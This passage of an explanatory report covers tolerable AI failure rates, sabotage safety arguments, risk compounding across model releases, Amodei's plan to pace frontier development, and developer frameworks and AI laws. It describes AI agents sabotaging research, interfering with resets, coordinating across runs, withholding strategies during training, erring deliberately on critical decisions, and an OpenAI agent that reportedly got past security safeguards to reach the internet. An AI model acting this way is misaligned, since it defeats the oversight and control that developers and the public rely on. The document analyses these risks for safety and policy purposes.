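For the fourth step, Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about every error and treat them all as parts of one plan to sabotage the research. They then ask how many bad actions sabotage would take, a number they call Z, and whether the agent could fit that many into one run. For example, an agent that takes 1,000 actions per run and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong makes one error per run on average. If its errors are independent, its chance of reaching Z in a run is:

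| Bad actions needed (Z) | Chance per run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 5 | 0.4% |
| 10 | About 1 in 9 million |

The same error rate is disastrous if one bad action is enough, and almost harmless if sabotage takes ten.

The resets matter because errors could otherwise accumulate. Over 1,000 runs, this agent would make about 1,000 errors, far more than it needs if it can build on its earlier work. The concern is realistic because OpenAI's agents left messages for one another before they attacked Hugging Face. Buhl and colleagues add that an agent might interfere with the resets. Separate runs might also coordinate without communicating, since they use the same model.

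Buhl and colleagues don't think developers could make this argument convincingly with 2025 techniques. A model might avoid certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them, and nobody knows how to rule that out reliably. The human judgements that the simulated judge imitates may also contain systematic errors.

Even if developers solve those problems, the argument fails in high-stakes settings. A few errors in these settings can cause unacceptable harm, so the fourth step is false by definition. The third step also fails, because further training can correct a mistake only after the model has made it. Buhl and colleagues suggest holding the debate over many candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out, though they are far from confident that this would work. They also hope developers could use early systems in low-stakes settings to research how to make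 later ones safe.

### When an average misleads

The chances in the table assume that errors are independent. Suppose the agent instead behaves perfectly in 999 of every 1,000 runs and gets every action wrong in the other one. Its average error rate is still 1 in 1,000, but its chance of making ten errors in a run is now also 1 in 1,000, about 9,000 times higher than before.

Errors can also coincide across users. Suppose 1,000 banks use the same trading model, and it malfunctions at each bank on one day in 1,000. Each bank's failure rate is the same whether or not the malfunctions are independent. If they are independent, about one bank is affected each day, and the others can absorb its losses. If a shared flaw causes them all, every bank is affected on the same day, about once in three years.

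An average error rate can also hide errors in the decisions that matter most. Suppose an agent makes a million decisions a year, and a mistake in any of ten of them would cause a disaster. A limit of 1 in 10,000 allows 100 errors a year. If these fall at random, the chance of a disaster is about 0.1% a year. But an agent that got only the ten critical decisions wrong would cause ten disasters with an error rate of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit.

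Errors could concentrate in critical decisions because such situations are rare in the training data, or because a misaligned model deliberately errs only when doing so would advance its aims. Buhl and colleagues think it plausible that the errors that survive training in their scheme might instead be inconsequential, if human judges are less likely to err on serious matters. Until someone shows this, critical decisions need their own limit. If people will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster over ten years, the agent must get no more than about 1 in 100,000 of its critical decisions wrong, however well it does on the rest.

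### Risk over successive models

People can renew a yearly budget for ordinary harm each January. They can't renew a budget for irrecoverable failure, so it has to cover every model that anyone will ever release. If the first release carries a risk r₁ of such a failure, the second r₂ and so on, the chance of surviving all of them is

(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃) × …

As long as no single release is certain to cause an irrecoverable failure, this product stays above zero only if the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite. Suppose the first model carries a 1% risk and developers halve the risk with every release. The sum is then 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …, which never exceeds 2%. Now suppose they can't reduce the risk below 0.1%. The sum then grows without limit, so an irrecoverable failure is eventually certain.

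| Number of releases | Total risk if it always halves | Total risk if it stops falling at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 64% |

Ten companies that each released three models a year would reach 100 releases in a little over three years, and 1,000 in about 33.

The risk of a serious failure could easily stop falling, because there is always some chance that the argument for a model's safety is wrong. If developers did keep halving the risk with each new model, starting from about 1 in 100, it would be about 1 in 50,000 for the tenth model and about 1 in 50 million for the twentieth, and nobody could confirm a risk that low by testing.

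People can also cap the total risk by stopping new releases. Twenty releases with a 0.1% risk each add up to about 2%, and the total stays there if nobody releases a twenty-first. If releases continue, safety has to improve faster than greater capability makes failures harder to recover from.

### Which policies follow?

A developer can restrict AI to uses where people can reverse a failure. For example, a model could draft payments for a person to send, or do research in a sealed data centre. This limits how much harm a failure can do, which is usually easier to check than a tiny failure rate. It also makes the AI less useful, since approving every payment takes up much of the time the model saves. The restrictions can also fail, as OpenAI's did when its agents reached the internet. Buhl and colleagues doubt that the most dangerous superhuman systems could be kept to low-stakes settings.

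Yampolskiy would instead build only narrow systems, which can do less damage when they fail because they are less capable. That means giving up whatever benefits only general systems can bring.

A third policy is to slow the growth of capability. If safety work halves the failure rate every year while use multiplied by severity grows tenfold, expected harm grows fivefold a year. Harm would hold steady if use multiplied by severity only doubled each year. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed an early scheme for slowing down, in which developers respond together when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. The most prominent plan in 2026 came from the head of a company that would have to slow down under it.

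### Amodei's plan

In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps towards what he calls pacing the frontier:

1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying compliance.

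Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second might require the US government to exempt companies from competition law, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly agreed to admit evaluators too.

Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He expects today's models to teach researchers much more. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

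Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed in November with an outline for a US law. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, summarises its main requirements:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally.
- Government testers, or outside testers with a licence, could block a model's release or further training.
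- Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Beyond certain capability thresholds, companies could not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security.

The last requirement comes closest to a tolerated failure rate that falls with capability.

Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for a law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company delayed the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 people to safety work. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model to make future ones more capable.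 Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got past security safeguards and reached the internet. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

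Olle Häggström (2026) thinks Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that people will lose control after six more generations of Claude. Six waits would delay that by 84 days. The law Amodei proposes would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, or 12 to 18 months over six generations. That is near the lower end of the year or two he hopes to gain. The real delay would probably be shorter, because companies could keep working with their older models during each wait.

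### Is the risk a roll of the dice?

Amodei argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed. Developers can never reduce the risks to zero, he writes, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small."

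Amodei is right that the failure rate isn't fixed. A hacking test in a properly sealed environment is less likely to end in a real break-in than one with a configuration error. But that doesn't show that any choice now available would make the risk of losing control of a superintelligence small enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that such a choice exists without arguing for it, while granting that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. "Very small" is also vague. It could mean 1% or one in a million, and only the second might stay tolerable when added up over successive models.

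The total risk also depends heavily on the least careful developer. If five companies each carry a 0.1% risk and a sixth carries 5%, the total is about 5.5%. If the five careful companies eliminated their own risk, the total would still be 5%. Amodei would address this partly through law and partly through what he calls a race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices.

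### Objections to slowing down

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that a company needs a lead over its rivals to afford costly precautions. If the leaders paused, he expects trailing companies to catch up and everyone to adopt riskier strategies. (The company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.)

Whether he is right depends on how likely a rival is to overtake a company that pauses, and how much more dangerous the rival would be. Suppose a leading company could launch now with a 5% risk of disaster, or pause and cut the risk to 3%. If a rival overtook it during the pause, the risk would be 20%. The pause reduces the total risk only if the chance of being overtaken is below about 12%. Nobody can estimate these numbers well, but the example shows why agreements with rivals matter so much to the case for slowing down.

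The writer Scott Alexander opposes a unilateral halt but would prefer a pause that everyone joined, including governments. Failing that, he would like the most safety-minded companies to pause together (quoted in Pace 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). If neither happens, he wants to leave room for those companies to build powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safe. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that this plan is functionally the same as that of people who openly want to dominate, since both groups race ahead believing they are the good guys.

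A company could also pause on a trial basis. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that it stop capability research, move staff to alignment and products, and resume if its rivals don't follow. That would limit how much of its lead it could lose. Irving admits that the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing, which companies seldom do.

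Others worry that a pause would never end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) considers a very long halt unlikely, because people would not forget about such a valuable technology. She thinks slowing AI too much would do far less harm than slowing it too little. Wolajacy's objection applies less to Amodei's plan than to a ban, since Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable.

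Enforcement is a more practical difficulty. Amodei compares outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that bank supervision works because the government can impose serious penalties. He doesn't trust the AI industry to restrain itself, and notes that Amodei didn't delay Anthropic's share offering despite his concerns. The law Amodei outlined in November would partly meet this objection by letting testers block a model. Regulators would still have to define "significantly more capable", or a company could avoid the waiting period by splitting a large improvement into several smaller releases.

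Finally, slowing down might be unnecessary if more capable systems fail less often. Some evidence suggests that they do. Newer Claude models, for example, committed severe misconduct less often in Anthropic's simulated hacking test. One commenter on Christiano's essay has since concluded that existing techniques are good enough to declare the low-stakes problem solved.

But to keep expected harm from rising, the failure rate has to fall at least as fast as use multiplied by severity grows. Misconduct in that test fell from about 80% of attempts to 30%, a factor of 2.7, while the number of messages people sent to ChatGPT grew almost sixfold in the year to June 2025. That growth doesn't include any rise in severity. These figures come from different companies and different kinds of use, so they don't show that total harm is rising. A developer could compare these rates for its own models by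 tracking how often each kind of failure happens, how much harm it does and how widely people use each new release. A fall in expected harm would be reassuring only for low-stakes uses.

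## What limits do AI developers and governments set today?

The leading AI companies set capability thresholds above which a model needs stronger safeguards, but they don't state what probability of disaster they would accept. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. The European Union and California expect developers to have safety frameworks but let them choose most of the limits. Bills before the US Congress would give a federal regulator more say.

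### Two kinds of limit

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a given harm, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model helps someone kill 1,000 people. A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, such as guiding a chemistry student through producing a nerve agent. A developer can test whether a model has reached a capability threshold without estimating how many people would attempt an attack or how often they would succeed.

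Capability is only a stand-in for risk. Suppose two models are equally good at hacking, but only 500 vetted security specialists can use one of them, while anyone can download the other. Both are on the same side of any capability threshold, although the downloadable model is far more dangerous. A developer also can't tell from capability thresholds whether its limit for hacking is as strict as its limit for biology. Risk thresholds would solve both problems, but nobody can yet reliably estimate the risk of an AI disaster.

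A developer can use risk thresholds and capability thresholds together. It first decides how much risk would be too much, then works out which capabilities would bring a model to that level, and relies mostly on those capability thresholds to make decisions. The risk threshold gives it a principled basis for setting the capability thresholds, rather than setting them wherever is convenient. If risk estimates improve, the developer can rely on them more directly. Regulators have a better claim than companies to set the risk threshold, since most of the people who bear the risk have no say in what a company does.

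### From a tolerated risk to a required safeguard

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, turned this idea into a procedure. Most of them work at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. A developer would follow five steps:

1. State a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity per unit of time.
2. Model, step by step, how the harm could happen.
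3. Choose a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a hacking test, and a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work, such as the share of attacks they block.
4. Calculate how good the safeguards must be at each level of danger.
5. If the safeguards fall short, stop development until they are good enough.

The second step comes from accident analysis in nuclear power and aviation. For AI, experts would have to estimate the steps that nobody can measure. For example, a developer might ask them which hacking tasks a model would have to master to raise a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into a large company by 10 percentage points, and then test its models on those tasks.

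An invented example shows how the numbers fit together. A developer decides to tolerate at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that criminals use its model to cause a week-long regional blackout. Its experts expect 20 gangs a year to try, and think a gang that gets into a power grid's control system has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a blackout that long. Let a be the chance that the model's help gets a gang into the control system, and m the share of attempts that the safeguards miss. The yearly risk is then about

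20 × m × a × 0.01

To keep this at or below 0.001, m × a must be no more than 0.005. The experts estimate a from the model's score on a hacking test, which determines how good the safeguards have to be:

| Score on the hacking test | Chance of getting in with the model's help | Share of attempts the safeguards must block |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% | None |
| 50% | 5% | 90% |
| 80% | 50% | 99% |

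If the safeguards block only 95% of attempts, a model that scores 80% carries a yearly risk of 5 in 1,000, five times the limit. The developer must then improve the safeguards or hold the model back. Campos and colleagues note that developers have few safeguards against the most serious risks, so they would mostly have to limit capability.

The procedure turns a limit that nobody could check directly into one that testers can check. Confirming a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 by observation would take thousands of years, but if the safeguards caught all of about 300 attempted attacks, that would show, at 95% confidence, that they miss fewer than 1 in 100. The rest of the calculation is less certain. If 200 gangs tried instead of 20, the risk would be ten times higher, and no test of the model would reveal it. Real criminals may also be better than testers at getting past the safeguards.

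The calculation covers only the scenarios someone thought of, so Campos and colleagues also want testers to search for dangers without a fixed list. For example, a developer might assume that a model knows only the biology it learned in training, but if the model can take in very long documents, a user could supply the missing research papers. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers who follow safety standards start from a system's intended use, but that frontier models also need a list of foreseeable misuses, which most organisations don't compile systematically.

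None of this determines how much risk to tolerate. Campos and colleagues illustrate the format of a risk tolerance with a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. At that limit, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years would be about 65%. They define the tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI, so companies would have to divide it among themselves. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process and that, until they do, companies should publish their own and consult the public about it.

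### What the companies commit to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, contains four capability thresholds. For each, Anthropic describes what it thinks any developer should be able to argue convincingly once a model crosses that threshold.

| What the model can do | What the developer should show |
|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
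| Replace the few world-leading specialists needed to design new kinds | Even well-funded groups won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Sabotage important work where people rely heavily on it | It won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | State-backed users and malicious employees won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and the model is unlikely to cause one itself |

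None of these standards is stated as a probability. If a model raised the chance of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, one assessor could call the increase significant because the risk had doubled, while another could dismiss it because it was only 1 in 10,000. Anthropic's risk assessments likewise use phrases such as "very unlikely". The company says it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It therefore asks for strong arguments, and concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as one.

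OpenAI and Google DeepMind also rely on capability thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for models with "high" capability in areas such as biology or hacking, and also during development for models with "critical" capability. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" in similar areas. Neither version set a maximum acceptable probability of disaster.

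Companies and lawmakers also define catastrophe differently. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's framework covers the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. California's AI safety law, SB 53, sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An accident that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under California's law but probably not under either company's framework. Anthropic addresses the state's definition in separate documents.

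Even a carefully worded capability threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes doubling the pace of AI progress. If computing power and efficiency together normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means fitting two years' improvement into one, an 81-fold gain. Anthropic has reworded this threshold twice since February. In July, it clarified that progress would not count as doubled if AI were only offsetting a slowdown that had other causes.

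Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected. In a document dated the day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Both judgements can be right, because Anthropic considers its overall rate of progress as well as what each model can do. But outsiders can't easily check whether a company has met a threshold that depends on the company's own expectations.

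### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, set a firmer limit. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, the company promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

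Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. It argues that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. If a careful company paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful one would become less able to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and won't promise to follow those recommendations alone. It still makes some promises that depend on its competitors:

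| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
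| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A highly capable model here means one that crosses the threshold for automated research. These promises don't cover a situation in which a close competitor has weak safeguards, which may well be the most likely case because the leading US companies are so close to one another. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

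Anthropic has since voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company could end a voluntary delay like this at any time, but it can also withdraw a written promise, as it did in February.

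In *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, the Center for AI Safety described the February change as the removal of a core safety commitment. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic went public, the center led a public protest called *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself warns could escape human control, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

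Anthropic (2026) announced the February change publicly and explained its reasons, so "quietly" is unfair. But the pledge is weaker, because Anthropic no longer promises to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors do. The statement doesn't propose a limit to replace that promise, and its signatories would struggle to agree on one. They include Nate Soares, who wants to ban research towards superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development.

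Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that Anthropic's safety policy has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors (AI Now Institute, *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*). Anthropic replies in effect that it handles other harms through its usage rules and separate research. Even if that works well, the policy sets no acceptable rate for the failures users are most likely to encounter.

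### How complete are the frameworks?

In December 2025, SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues), which scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria based on the method of Campos and colleagues. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54%, so most could have improved a great deal by adopting one another's practices.

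| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every company's best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Assigning responsibility and oversight | 20% | 75% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Without a stated tolerance, outsiders can't tell whether a company's safeguards are good enough or whether it later decides to accept more risk. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks. For loss of control, they typically described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use.

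Much of what the companies promised was optional. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who in other industries can challenge managers who are under commercial pressure.

The scores measure what companies put in writing, and a company may be more or less careful in practice. SaferAI designed the standard it marked against, so a company with a sound but different approach could score badly. Anthropic was scored before the February rewrite, in which it dropped its promise to pause but added regular risk assessments and, in some circumstances, outside review of them. Its score could now be higher or lower.

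### Is it enough to be no worse than the competition?

Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk against their competitors' and warned that this could let standards slip across the industry. For example, OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after checking that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk. If companies only had to match the weakest safeguards on the market, a single careless release would lower the standard for everyone and could raise total risk.

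Comparing marginal risk makes most sense for misuse, because someone who wants to make a weapon needs only one model that will help. Even for misuse, the baseline can change. If a competitor with weak safeguards later strengthens them, a company that relaxed its own in the meantime becomes the attackers' best option. The comparison is much less reassuring for loss of control, because each system could escape separately.

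Anthropic defends considering competitors on the grounds that ignoring them could make the world less safe. Suppose a careful company's models carry a 1% risk of catastrophe per year and its only rival's carry 5%, for a total of about 6%. If the careful company paused, the total would fall to 5%, provided the rival behaved as before. But the rival might gain customers and money, and would no longer have a competitor whose safety methods it could copy. If its risk rose above about 6% as a result, the pause would have increased the total risk.

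Amodei says he founded Anthropic because he believed it could reduce the total risk in this way. He also accepts that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger, and a company that profits from continuing has an obvious reason to believe it should.

If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic partly justifies going ahead by comparing itself with other developers, its policy requires it to publish an analysis of how its safeguards compare and what benefits it expects from continuing. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must approve the assessment along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

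These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use the argument casually, but they don't set a level of total risk at which it would have to stop. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic would prefer that third parties, possibly national regulators, judge the safety arguments of every frontier developer. No developer would then have to choose between accepting more risk and falling behind a less careful rival.

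### What Europe and California require

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks have extra legal duties. They can show they comply by signing a code of practice and submitting a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. Under the code, published in July 2025, each developer must define measurable tiers for every systemic risk it identifies, based mainly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. The developer must also justify the risks it accepts, allow a safety margin, and not go ahead if a risk is unacceptable.

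The code therefore requires a limit but leaves the developer to propose it and the AI Office to review it. Companies that apply to build reactors under the new US rules similarly propose their own risk targets, but nuclear regulators have decades of experience with such proposals, while AI regulators have very little.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, which must also cover models they use only internally. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, the law could discourage developers from stating a numerical limit. The fines are also small for the largest companies. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its share offering, about 81,000 times the maximum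 fine for one violation.

### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in how much they would leave to developers.

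Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Developers would presumably keep setting most of their own limits unless the regulator considered a model dangerous enough to block. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so the regulator would decide what risk was acceptable for each release. This approach is the closest to how governments regulate aircraft and reactors.

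The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, so that it could rule out some risks in advance. Developers would be liable for harm when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months, and developers could release several new models in that time.

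Anthropic has proposed its own rules. Mowshowitz describes a leaked Anthropic draft bill as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. In October, he doubted that passing it would be better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. In his November essay, Amodei argued instead that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. None of the three bills in Congress would override stronger state laws.

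Amodei also wrote that complying with an AI law shouldn't protect a company from liability, a position that Mowshowitz strongly supports. Courts would then also help decide what risk is acceptable. A developer that met every official limit could still have to pay for harm if a court found that it had not taken reasonable care.
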